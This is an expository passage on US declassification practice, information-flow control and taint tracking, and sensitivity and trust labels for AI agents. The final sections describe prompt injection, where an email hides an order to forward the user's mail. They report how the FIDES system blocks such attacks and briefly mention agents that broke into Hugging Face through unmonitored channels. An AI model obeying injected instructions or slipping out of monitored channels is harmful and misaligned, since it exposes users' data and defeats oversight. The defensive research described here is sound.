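| From the first decisions to 1998 | 96 | 59 | 22 | 15 | National Archives |
| May 1996 to September 2000 | 218 | 86 | 88 | 44 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | Information Security Oversight Office |

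The second row includes the first, which comes from the National Archives (1998). Without that overlap, the later period has 122 documents, of which the panel released 27 in full, or 22%, compared with 61% before. The rate fell even though the panel had not become more timid. The panel's explanation, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, was that agencies seemed to be taking its earlier rulings into account, so most of the later documents arrived with parts already declassified and often little left to release.

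The panel has a large backlog. In fiscal 2017 it received 577 appeals and decided 50. In fiscal 2024 it received 34, decided 14 and closed another 44 because they were invalid or the appellant had withdrawn them. About 1,200 were waiting. The backlog shrank by 24 cases that year, and at that pace the panel would need about 50 years to clear it.

On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents, dated 1950 to 1975, from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant director of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover. The Information Security Oversight Office lists them under appeal 2008-026, a number from 18 years earlier. The panel moved faster on appeals 2022-008 and 2023-001, which it ruled on when it declassified records about the September 11 attacks for their 25th anniversary. LLRX complained that appellants have little idea when their turn will come because the panel weighs several factors instead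 of taking cases in order.

Three people filed 69% of the 1,195 pending appeals that LLRX counted: a retired Air Force officer (424), a historian at the National Security Archive (269) and an author (127). Journalists can seldom wait ten years for a document, so historians and other researchers file most of the appeals. As a result, the panel rules on a narrower range of secrets than the government keeps.

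The appeals panel's rulings would do more good if agencies applied them to similar records. LLRX found in 2024 that agencies largely did not, and noted that the panel publishes no real opinion explaining its reasons. *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (Information Security Oversight Office, August 2026) now requires agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings and to follow those rulings in later reviews.

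The new procedures also address the backlog of appeals. In announcing them, the Information Security Oversight Office said that more than half of the pending appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline. The panel may send these cases back, giving the agency another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. The notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline, so a requester who has waited ten years could wait another year and still have no decision. Joint rulings on similar appeals look more promising, since one decision could resolve dozens of cases.

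### What the panel's record measures

Requesters choose what to appeal, so the table doesn't show that agencies wrongly withhold four documents in five.

Suppose an agency reviews 10,000 documents. It releases 8,950, rightly withholds 1,000 and wrongly withholds 50. Requesters often know the subject well and can guess which refusals are weak, so they appeal 40 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the right ones. A panel that decided every appeal correctly would release 40 of those 50 documents, a reversal rate of 80%. Yet the agency was wrong in only about 5% of its refusals and 0.5% of its reviews.

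The reversal rate can also understate an agency's mistakes. If requesters appealed at random, or gave up on the worst cases because of the wait, the rate could be low even for an agency that made many mistakes. The panel also chooses which cases to decide, which can further skew the rate.

As with other requests, the secrecy may have been justified when the agency refused, and a partial release may be small. In fiscal 2024 the panel released at least part of 79% of documents, but the ones it released in full contained only 32% of the pages. Still, the panel's decisions show that officials from other agencies often see no need to withhold information that the owning agency wants to keep secret, though they can't show how often that would happen with documents nobody has appealed.

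### Challenges from inside

People with access to classified information see far more of it than historians do. Obama's order says that those who believe a label is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and it forbids retribution. They can go to the appeals panel if the agency refuses or doesn't answer within 120 days.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined these challenges at the Defense and State Departments in April 2021. It found that both departments had formal and informal procedures for them, the Federation of American Scientists reported. One formal challenge led the Defense Department to declassify information about military personnel overseas. But defense officials told the auditors that they had "few, if any" formal challenges and relied more on informal ones.

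Informal challenges are attractive because a colleague can fix a wrong label with a phone call. But they leave no record, so nobody can count them, learn from them or appeal the result.

Earlier figures look better mainly because of a few offices. The Defense Department reported 633 formal challenges in fiscal 2016, and 98% came from the Pacific Command (496) and the Missile Defense Agency (126). The next year the department reported 677, of which its large intelligence agencies contributed no more than three. Two organizations are unlikely to have had nearly all the mistaken classifications. The Federation's explanation is that a few offices encourage or at least tolerate challenges, while most are unaware of the procedure or discourage it.

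Agencies across the government overturned 17.5% of the classification decisions that were challenged in 2016. More than four million people had clearances, so even a modest rise in challenges would mean more people checking these decisions than any inspectorate could provide. Few challenges now reach the appeals panel outside the agency. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided one, from someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified.

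The auditors found that members of Congress can challenge a label at either department but, unlike cleared staff, can't appeal to the panel. Senator Chris Murphy tried to appeal to it in 2020, without success.

### The president and the board that advises him

The president's authority comes from the Constitution, and the appeals panel exists to help him exercise it. He can declassify a record without referring it to anyone. Trump used this power early in his second term. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, lists his memorandum on the immediate declassification of material from Crossfire Hurricane, the FBI's investigation of possible links between his 2016 campaign and Russia.

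The authority to declassify has limits. The Atomic Energy Act sets a separate procedure for declassifying Restricted Data. In a 2020 case between *The New York Times* and the CIA, a federal appeals court held that even a president must follow established procedures to declassify information, so a casual remark about a secret program doesn't declassify the records on it.

A president can also give the power to someone else. In July 2026, Trump said that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that a person who did not care about exposing cyber operations, damaging foreign relationships or getting people killed "could declassify a lot". One person with no duty to consult may release a page without ever learning what it reveals. Referral has the opposite weakness, because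 five agencies with a veto may keep a harmless page secret for decades.

Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000 to promote openness, but gave it no authority to release records. The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. The board can study records, hold meetings and recommend releases to the president, who does not have to follow its recommendations.

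In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board asked that two groups of 9/11 Commission records get priority for declassification. The first is a 7,000-word summary of what presidents' daily intelligence briefings contained about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks. The second is 17 interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. Both were still classified when the report came out in May 2026, although the commission had wanted them released.

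The summary would fill perhaps 15 to 20 pages, so a shortage of reviewers can't fully explain a delay of two decades. The commission closed in 2004, and the 25-year rule won't apply to its last papers until the end of 2029. Until then, the board can draw attention to the papers. It invited three senators to speak about the September 11 records at a public meeting in the Capitol in January 2026.

### Releases that went wrong

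Faster declassification also releases more records that should have stayed secret. In the late 1990s, agencies were declassifying old paper records in bulk, and some boxes contained nuclear weapons data. Congress responded with the Kyl-Lott amendments of 1998 and 1999. The first required reviewers to check records page by page before release, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain such data. The second extended the search to records that were already public.

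By 2006 the Energy Department had spent about $22 million surveying more than 200 million released pages and had withdrawn about 6,640, according to the National Security Archive. That is one page in 30,000, at roughly $3,300 per page withdrawn. This would be a low price for protecting a usable bomb design, but most of the pages held older facts about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the United States had once stored them. Some had been open to any visitor for years, and withdrawing them could not recover copies already made.

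Other agencies were also removing records from the open shelves of the National Archives, mostly without telling the public. After historians noticed in 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office audited the withdrawals. It found that agencies had removed at least 25,315 records since 1995. It judged that 64% of a sample of 1,353 records clearly met the standards for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. If the sample was typical, agencies had wrongly withdrawn about 6,000 records.

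These figures are better evidence of agencies' judgment than the appeals panel's record, because auditors, not frustrated requesters, chose the sample. But they cover only records that an agency had selected for removal. The auditors also criticized some of the withdrawals that met the standards, since withdrawing a published document can draw attention to the secret in it. In one case the CIA had removed plainly unclassified records to disguise which ones it cared about.

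Obama's order makes such withdrawals harder. To reclassify a released record, an agency head must personally approve the decision, document by document, and find that it will prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". The agency must also be reasonably able to recover the information without attracting attention. For open records at the National Archives, the director of the oversight office must also agree.

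The release of the Kennedy assassination files in March 2025 exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some of them former congressional staff who were still alive. Trump had ordered the files declassified that January, and the National Archives put tens of thousands of pages online, many without their earlier redactions. The government then had to offer the people affected help against identity theft.

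None of those numbers was a national security secret. A redaction can keep a secret from an enemy or protect a living person's details from a thief, and declassification removes only the first reason for it. A reviewer in a hurry can overlook the need to protect personal details. Under Obama's order, an agency that declassifies information in mandatory review may still withhold it if another law permits.

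### Letting machines review

Human reviewers will soon face far more material. The Clinton presidential library holds 4 terabytes of digital records and the Obama library holds 250, according to *AI and Declassification* (Klein 2024). Mark Bradley, a former head of the oversight office, told Federal News Network that the government had far too few reviewers and that machines would have to do much of the marking and declassifying.

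In an early test, Souza, Coelho and colleagues trained programs on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to predict which ones officials had classified (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, 2016). The programs could identify 90% of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11% of the others.

If a program with those error rates sorted 100,000 old cables, of which 5% still needed protection, it would catch 4,500 of the 5,000 sensitive ones and also flag up to 10,450 harmless ones. People could then read about 15,000 cables instead of 100,000, but the 500 sensitive cables it missed would be released unless somebody checked the rest. The test also treated the officials' labels as correct, although the researchers found many examples of both over-classification and under-classification among them.

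The State Department began using machine learning on its 25-year-old cables in 2022, made its first release from this work in late 2023, and had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. It trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers. Officials have reported that the program agreed with human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time in the first pilot. That is less impressive if nearly all the cables are harmless, because when reviewers release 97% of a batch, a program that releases everything agrees with them 97% of the time. It would be more useful to know what share of sensitive cables the program let through and what share of harmless ones it held back.

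If a model trained on past decisions copies cautious reviewers exactly, it will repeat their needless refusals to declassify, and do so faster. The appeals panel's rulings could partly correct this, since each gives a second opinion on a refusal, but they cover few documents, most of them disputed.

Klein, a former chairman of the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism, worries that foreign governments can use language models to guess the redacted words in released records. The surrounding text gives clues, and the size of each black box shows the length of what is missing. If an agency first releases a page with cuts and later without them, or if a spy steals the full version, an adversary can train a model on the difference. Most guesses might be wrong, but an analyst needs only a few good ones. Next year's models may also be able to guess words that today's models can't.

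Klein argues that language models could make it much easier to piece together secrets from seemingly harmless records, the risk described by the mosaic theory. Like that theory, his argument doesn't show which pages matter. He still thinks a drastic cut in releases would damage public trust too much. He wants agencies to use language models to try to recover the redacted information in their own documents before publishing them, which would at least identify specific pages to worry about.

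Klein also suggests that new reports follow a Canadian practice of replacing the missing words with a short description in square brackets, which hides their length. Readers then have to trust whoever writes the description. For court opinions and oversight reports, he would have the court or oversight body that wrote the document write the description, and the agency would only confirm that it contains no secrets.

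## Taint tracking in computer programs and the rules for declassification

When an analyst copies a sonar's range from a secret briefing into an email, somebody has to remember to copy the label too. A computer can do this automatically using information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. This removes one source of human error, but a computer that strictly copies every label along with the data can over-classify faster than any office.

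### A label that only rises

ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system of the 1960s that let people with different clearances use one IBM mainframe at the same time. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described how it labelled new files. It used the four government levels from Unclassified to Top Secret, plus up to 16 compartments, which restrict access by project or subject. Each session began with the lowest level and no compartments. Whenever the user opened a file, the system updated the session's record:

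new level = the higher of the old level and the file's level

new compartments = the old compartments plus the file's compartments

Any file the user then created received this accumulated label, which Weissman called the high-water mark and compared to the ring around a bathtub.

Suppose an analyst logs in, opens a Secret file and then writes an invitation to an office party. The scheme labels the invitation Secret, though it would have been Unclassified if the analyst had written it before opening the file. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "rarely underclassifies" but tends to over-classify files created late in a session. He also reported that computer operators feared automatic labels in general would over-classify too many files, while security officers feared they would under-classify too many.

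Users could lower a session's clearance, but not below the high-water mark. A file's owner could later change its access control information, which apparently included the classification, and the system could log the change. So someone inconvenienced by a needless label could often remove it, unlike the analyst who wrote the sonar briefing. The security controls took only about 5% of the development effort and normally used 1% or 2% of the processor's time.

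But the high-water mark did not make the system secure. Denning (1976) pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that it protected only new files. As she read Weissman's description, a program with Top Secret clearance could read a Top Secret file and write the contents into an existing Unclassified one. ADEPT-50 could therefore over-classify a harmless file, such as a party invitation, and still leak classified information.

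### Denning's lattice

Denning's model gives a general test for such leaks. It starts with a set of labels and a relation, written A → B, meaning that information labelled A may flow into something labelled B. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must also hold, since otherwise a program could move information from A to C through B even though the rules forbid moving it there directly.

Any two labels also have a join, written A ⊕ B. This is the least restrictive label to which both A and B may flow. A finite set of labels with these properties and a lowest label forms what mathematicians call a lattice. If a program computes a value from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

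label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Labels can be sets of categories instead of ranked levels like Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. In Denning's example, a database holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of these record types. Medical data may not flow into a financial file, or financial data into a medical one. A program that checks whether illness put people into debt uses both, so its result is labelled {medical, financial}. The result may go into a file with that label or with all three types, but not into a file labelled only {medical}.

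If a flow fails the test, the system can block it or raise the label of b. Raising the label keeps the program running, but people who need the result may no longer be allowed to see it. It can also leak information, because a user who can no longer see a file after its label rises learns that something secret has affected it.

### Noninterference and why programs break it

The usual formal goal of information-flow control is noninterference, which means that secret inputs have no effect on anything a public observer can see. A program fails this test if an observer could tell apart two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. The computer scientist Zdancewic traces the formal definition to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982.

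This goal is stricter than preventing copies of a secret. A program that reveals only whether a salary is odd or even fails to meet it, because the output still depends on the salary.

Most useful programs that handle secrets also violate noninterference. A password checker has to accept the guess "tiger" if the stored password is "tiger" and reject it if the password is "piano", so its public answer depends on the secret. To satisfy noninterference, it would have to give every guess the same answer, which would make it useless. A payroll program that publishes average pay has the same problem, as does a shop that sends a customer a document after payment. Each needs a declassification, which in computer security means a permitted release of confidential data.

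### How a secret leaks without being copied

A clinic's program might store a secret fact about a patient in the variable `diabetic`. The variable `flag` and the log start out public.

```
copy = diabetic
flag = false
if diabetic:
    flag = true
write flag to log
```

The first line copies the secret, which is an explicit flow. The fourth line stores only the constant `true`, but the program reaches that line only if the patient is diabetic, so `flag` ends up with the same value as the secret. This is an implicit flow, and anyone who reads the log can learn the diagnosis.

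Implicit flows are hard to detect while a program is running. If the patient is diabetic, a monitor can detect that `flag` changes inside a branch that depends on a secret, and raise the label on `flag`. If the patient is not diabetic, the program skips that line, so the monitor has no change to detect, but the value `false` in the log reveals just as much. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, call these two cases observable and hidden implicit flows.

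Denning describes a small program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that uses hidden flows to defeat a simple monitor. It sets b and c to false. If the secret a is false, it sets c to true. Then, if c is false, it sets b to true. When a is true, c stays false and keeps its public label, so the test of c appears public and the program sets b to true. When a is false, c becomes true and secret, and b stays false. In both cases b ends up equal to a, with a public label.

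A monitor can close this gap by treating everything the program does after it branches on secret data as secret. Suppose the clinic's program then publishes the day's opening hours, and another program counts the log entries each night.

| Data | Label if the monitor tracks explicit flows only | Label if it treats everything after the branch as secret |
|---|---|---|
| `copy` | Secret | Secret |
| `flag` | Public | Secret |
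| The log | Public | Secret |
| Nightly count of log entries | Public | Secret |
| Opening hours | Public | Secret |

Tracking only explicit flows misses the leak. The stricter monitor catches it but also marks the opening hours as secret, although they have nothing to do with any patient. Because the log has one label for the whole file, a single patient's entry restricts every other entry, every program that reads the log, and whatever those programs write.

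A running program's label can never safely be lowered, and the program passes that label to the data it writes. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, concluded that this label creep made such systems too restrictive for general use.

### Checking a program before it runs

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can examine both branches of an if statement before the program runs. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning showed how to build this kind of check into most compilers of their day. The check can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its secret inputs.

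In modern versions of this method, the compiler keeps a label for the current point in the program. Inside `if diabetic`, this label is secret, so the compiler rejects the assignment to the public variable `flag`. After the branch, the label returns to public. This is safe because the program reaches the next line whether or not the patient is diabetic, so the opening hours can stay public. As Sabelfeld and Myers explain, a monitor has information about only one run, while a compiler can rule out leaks on every path through the branch.

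The reset is safe only if the program always gets past the branch. If one path loops forever, an outsider can learn the secret by noticing that the program has stopped responding.

Compile-time checks also produce false positives. If the clinic's program set `flag` to true in both branches, the log would leak nothing, but a simple checker would still reject the program. Programmers also have to add labels to the code, and the check requires source code, which security analysts often don't have, especially for programs they suspect are malicious.

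### Taint explosion and under-tainting

Analysts in that position commonly use taint tracking. They mark, or taint, some data as it enters a computer, such as everything that arrives from the network. A monitor then copies the mark to whatever the computer calculates from that data, often separately for every byte of memory, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a forbidden place. *Cipherfix* (2022), a paper on protecting programs from leaks through encrypted memory, gives the standard names for the two errors. Overtainting, or marking too much data, produces false positives, and undertainting, or marking too little, produces false negatives.

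Staicu and colleagues measured the tradeoff in 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. In most of them, the amount of marked data rose steadily as the program ran. Following implicit flows as well as explicit ones increased this label creep by more than 40% and required the monitor to track about 2.5 times as many operations.

Tracking explicit flows alone was enough to detect most of the known problems. Detecting some scripts that spied on web users also required tracking observable implicit flows, such as the change to `flag` when the patient is diabetic. Hidden flows occurred in only five programs, and tracking them exposed no further problems but stopped some runs early. One strategy for handling them halts a program as soon as it changes a public variable inside a secret branch, before anyone knows whether the value will leave the computer.

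The researchers picked programs with known weaknesses and did not claim they were typical. Most contained honest mistakes, and a programmer who makes an honest mistake has no reason to hide a leak in a branch that doesn't run. Someone who knew that a monitor didn't track hidden flows could use Fenton's trick on purpose. The study supports light tracking for finding bugs in trusted code, but not for containing code written to steal secrets.

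Tracking becomes much harder when it covers a whole computer. *On Information Flow for Intrusion Detection* (Al-Saleh and Crandall, 2010) illustrates this with a program that converts text from one format to another by looking up each input character in a table. The table contains nothing secret or suspicious. The input only determines which entries the program reads, but together those entries reproduce the whole message in the new format. A monitor that ignores this connection loses track of the text at the first conversion, and ordinary work such as cutting and pasting involves such conversions all the time.

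One remedy is to mark anything a program fetches from an address that depends on marked data. This is called pointer tainting, because a pointer is a stored memory address. But operating systems keep many of their records in chains, where each record holds the address of the next. If a marked value helps select the first record, everything in that record becomes marked, including the address of the second. The mark can then pass down the chain to records that have nothing to do with the original data. Al-Saleh and Crandall write that when a monitor follows addresses or branches in this cautious way, everything in the system quickly becomes tainted. This is called a taint explosion, and it makes the marks useless to an analyst because nearly everything has one.

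In 2009 the security researchers Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos tested pointer tainting as a way to catch keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a user types. The method marks every keystroke and watches for marked data in programs that should not have it. They found that pointer tainting itself created the conditions for false alarms. If the mark spreads to 95 of the 100 programs running on a computer, including the only keylogger, the monitor catches the keylogger, but 94 of its 95 alarms are false.

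Slowinska and Bos looked for ways to stop taint from spreading. Most were impractical and still produced many false alarms, or made the monitor much worse at detecting attacks, or both. They concluded that pointer tainting was fundamentally unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically.

Others had used pointer tainting to catch attackers who corrupt a program's memory by sending it malicious data. A rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), argued that many of the criticisms applied only to the analysis of malicious software and that pointer tainting was still promising against memory corruption. The 2009 study had allowed it some value there, though it expected the technique to miss attacks and ruled it out on the x86 processors used in most PCs. In reply, *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (Slowinska and Bos, 2010) kept to the verdict on pointers but accepted, in its subtitle,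 that tainting in general had a point. The titles overstate how much the two sides disagreed about keyloggers.

Al-Saleh and Crandall wanted to replace the yes-or-no mark with a number. Their prototype estimated how much information each byte carried from the marked source, and reduced the estimate when the connection was weak. Each byte needed a two-byte label, which tripled the memory required. The estimates can be wrong, and the method assumes that the attacker is not running code designed to remove the marks. Al-Saleh and Crandall did not claim that their prototype could detect attacks reliably.

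For a given method of tracking, following more kinds of connection reduces undertainting and increases overtainting. A better method can sometimes reduce both, as a compiler does when it examines both branches, but it needs more information about the program. Even a perfectly precise method can't make a password checker satisfy noninterference, because the checker's answer depends on the password, so somebody has to be allowed to lower the answer's label.

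### Each owner lifts its own restriction

One page of a government document can contain secrets that belong to several agencies. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov designed the decentralized label model, first published in 1997, for the same situation in computer programs. A label is a list of policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers that owner allows. Someone may read the data only if every owner on the list allows it.

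Suppose Ana applies for a loan. Her salary has the label {Ana: Ana}, which means that Ana owns the policy and allows only herself to read the data. The bank's secret formula for scoring customers has the label {Bank: Bank}. A program that both trust uses the salary and the formula to calculate a score, and the join keeps both policies:

{Ana: Ana; Bank: Bank}

Neither Ana nor the bank may read the score, since neither is on both lists. If the bank decides that one score reveals too little of its formula to matter, it can remove its own policy. The label becomes {Ana: Ana}, so Ana can see her score. The bank still can't pass the score to an advertiser, because only Ana, or a program acting with her authority, can relax her policy.

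This removes the need for a central official whom everyone must trust with everything. But one absent or unwilling owner can keep a result secret from everyone else, as with referrals between agencies.

Myers built the model into a version of the Java programming language so that a compiler could check most of the labels. *SIF*, a 2007 paper by Chong, Vikram and Myers, described a framework that applied language-based checks of this kind to web applications. Programmers could write the policies into the code, and users could set their own requirements while the application was running.

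In a password checker, the website owns the policy on the stored password and the user owns the policy on the guess. The result of comparing them carries both policies. The website removes its policy from the result so that the user can learn whether the guess was right. Only code with the website's authority can do this, but that code could also release the whole password, because the model limits who may lift a restriction and not how much information they release.

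### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

An attacker can also misuse a program's legitimate authority to declassify. For example, a help page might be allowed to declassify one line of a confidential file and take the line number from the web address. The programmer meant it to show line 3, which contains a phone number, but a visitor can change the 3 to an 8 and get the password on line 8.

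In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed a rule against this called robust declassification. A system is robust if an attacker who can interfere with it, for example by changing some of its inputs, can learn nothing that they could not have learned by only watching it. To enforce this, a compiler can require that untrusted data influence neither what information a program releases nor whether it releases it, a requirement the help page fails because the visitor chooses the line.

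A password checker also breaks the rule, which forbids an attacker from learning something by choosing a different input. If an attacker guesses "rosebud", accounts with the passwords "tiger" and "piano" look the same, since both reject the guess. But the attacker can tell them apart by guessing "tiger", which only the first account accepts.

Later versions of the rule deal with this through endorsement, which lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Endorsement does for trust what declassification does for secrecy. Once the programmer endorses the guess, the rule ignores what an attacker can learn by changing it. The rule still prevents the attacker from affecting what is released in other ways, such as replacing the stored password with a credit card number or making the program release something at another point. The programmer has to decide whether it is safe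 to let strangers choose the guess.

### What, who, where and when

By 2005 researchers had proposed many rules for declassification, and Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted them by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when it happens. A policy usually has to cover more than one of these, as the example of a password checker shows.

| Question | A rule for the password checker | A leak the rule would allow by itself |
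|---|---|---|
| What? | Release only whether the guess equals the stored password | An attacker makes millions of guesses |
| Who? | Only code with the website's authority may release anything | That code prints the whole password |
| Where? | Release data only at the line that returns the answer | Earlier code has put a card number in place of the answer |
| When? | Release data only in response to the first three guesses | The first response contains the whole password |

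Rules about what a program may release are weaker forms of noninterference. For a password checker, such a rule requires that if two possible passwords give the same answer to a guess, everything else the public can see is also the same. When someone guesses "tiger", the checker may reveal whether that is the password, but if it isn't, the checker may not reveal that the real password has five letters.

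The policy has to say which question the program may answer, not just how many bits it may reveal. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but some questions expose a secret much faster than others. Suppose a four-digit PIN is chosen at random from 10,000 possibilities. An attacker who can only guess the whole PIN needs about 5,000 guesses on average. An attacker who can ask whether the PIN is above some number needs at most 14 questions, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities and 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

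A limit of three guesses reduces the chance of finding one person's PIN to 3 in 10,000. But an attacker who made three guesses at each of a service's 100,000 accounts would still expect to open about 30. The policy's author has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and whether reducing it would justify locking out forgetful customers.

The formal guarantees also hold only relative to a model of what an attacker can observe, as Sabelfeld and Myers explain. A program that checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first mistake takes slightly longer when the first digit is right. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 40 guesses, ten for each digit. Sabelfeld and Myers list timing and power consumption among several hidden channels. Many proofs of noninterference leave timing out.

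Within those limits, the rules can guarantee a good deal. Suppose a payroll program may publish the average of ten salaries. A dishonest programmer could replace all ten with Ana's salary and then publish the "average", which would reveal her salary. The release would use the permitted line of code and the employer's authority, but a rule about what the program may release can catch it if the rule refers to the original ten salaries. Declassifications written into the code also give a human reviewer a short list of places to examine, which a secrecy stamp usually doesn't provide.

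Someone still has to judge whether a permitted release is harmless. If the same employer lets a program publish average pay for every department, each person in a two-person department can work out what the other earns. A compiler would accept the program, because it publishes exactly what the policy allows.

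## Sensitivity labels in AI agents

A compiler can leave a clinic's opening hours public because it can check from the code that they don't depend on any patient's diagnosis. A language model contains no such code to check. It computes each word of its output from its whole context, which is all the text it has received so far, including the user's request, documents, and tool results. Any part of the context may have influenced any part of the answer, so a cautious tracker gives every answer the join of all the labels in the context.

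Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read her last twelve emails, find out when the project meeting starts and post the time in the team's chat. All eight members of the team may read eleven of the emails, including the fourth, which gives the time as 3 pm on Thursday. The twelfth is from the personnel department and concerns a colleague's illness, so only Ana and the department may read it. Because the assistant has read all twelve emails and only Ana may read them all, the monitor stops it from posting the time to her seven colleagues. The emails also stay in the context, so the assistant can't post anything else in the chat until someone clears the conversation or lifts the restriction.

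The restriction is sometimes justified. If Ana had asked the assistant to choose a time, and it had avoided Thursday morning because the sick colleague had a hospital appointment then, the same words would reveal a little of the confidential email. The tracker can't distinguish between these two cases.

Agents also need trust labels to guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or other text the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's latest email to a stranger. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data a trust label as well as a secrecy label. Its rules forbid many consequential actions, such as sending money, when the agent's context contains untrusted text. Most email comes from other people, so a simple agent under these rules soon can't do much. In a simulated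 Slack workspace with no attacker, enforcing the rules cut the share of tasks such an agent completed from 93.3% to 20%.

### Rearranging the agents

A developer could divide Ana's request between two agents, so that the one that posts in the chat never reads the personnel email. Gregory and colleagues simulated how much dividing work this way helps. They generated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, each a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and ran them on ten network layouts without using a language model. Most experiments used five agents and 20 tool calls. An agent that passed a message along also took on the message's label.

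The researchers measured utility loss, the share of tool calls that brought in sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label. They compared each layout with an ideal network, which links two agents directly whenever one needs the other's result, and only then. The difference in utility loss is the excess that the layout causes.

With four sensitive calls out of 20, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which messages pass through a central coordinator, about 4 for a hierarchy and about 3 for a ring. A network linking every pair of agents did as well as the ideal one. In a star, the coordinator soon acquires a sensitive label and passes it on to agents that never needed the sensitive data.

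Utility loss tended to be lower in networks with higher density, meaning a larger share of their possible links. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.96, close to a perfect inverse relationship, but it was calculated from only nine networks, five of them random.

Raising the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate memory keeps some labels from spreading. But linking every pair of agents takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and somebody has to monitor each link. Random networks with far fewer links performed almost as well. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also slows label creep, but this helped the ideal network most, so the excess loss of the imperfect layouts rose. Labels still spread in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that agents also need a way to declassify.

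The simulation measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks fail. A call under a sensitive label may still be allowed, for example if it saves a confidential note in a private folder. The researchers also assigned tools to agents at random in most runs, whereas a developer would usually group related tools. Finally, the simulated agents communicate only over the links they are given, and labels can't follow data through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover. Gregory and colleagues mention the OpenAI agents that communicated through shared channels in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

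### Passing data on unread

The coordinator in a star picks up labels because it reads what it forwards. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets an agent handle data without reading it. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar.

1. The agent calls the tool that reads email. If a field has a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES stores the field in memory and gives the main model only a name for it, such as `email_3_body`.
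2. The main model passes that name to an isolated model that has no tools, and asks whether the email requests a meeting. The software forces the isolated model to answer yes or no.
3. The main model reads the answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the participants into another named variable.
4. The main model passes this variable, still unread, to the calendar tool.

An attacker's email can mislead the isolated model, but the main model receives only a yes or a no, so the worst result here is a false calendar entry. Someone still has to write a rule that accepts an answer drawn from untrusted text, which is a small endorsement. If the text is secret, accepting the answer is also a small declassification.

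FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so that a rule can treat a yes-or-no answer differently from free text. But joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many questions the agent has asked. The agent could still extract a whole PIN one answer at a time.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated applications, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

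| Tasks | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent. With rules, no attack that broke them succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables let FIDES complete some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent on average, and 16 more with o1, which reasons at greater length. Travel tasks were the exception, because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted text anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and newer models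 would probably do better.

These tests provide little evidence about Ana's problem, because the researchers hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was secret. They also didn't use the forced yes-or-no answers, and they marked as untrusted the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, which a developer would not know in advance. The formal guarantee has a gap too. Someone who can watch which tools an agent calls may learn something about the secret that led to the choice. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because full noninterference would block too much.

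Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on less information than it should. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions. GPT-4o judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading any of the descriptions. The agent broke no rule, and the task counted as a success. Microsoft (2026) now offers FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

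### Removing what did not matter

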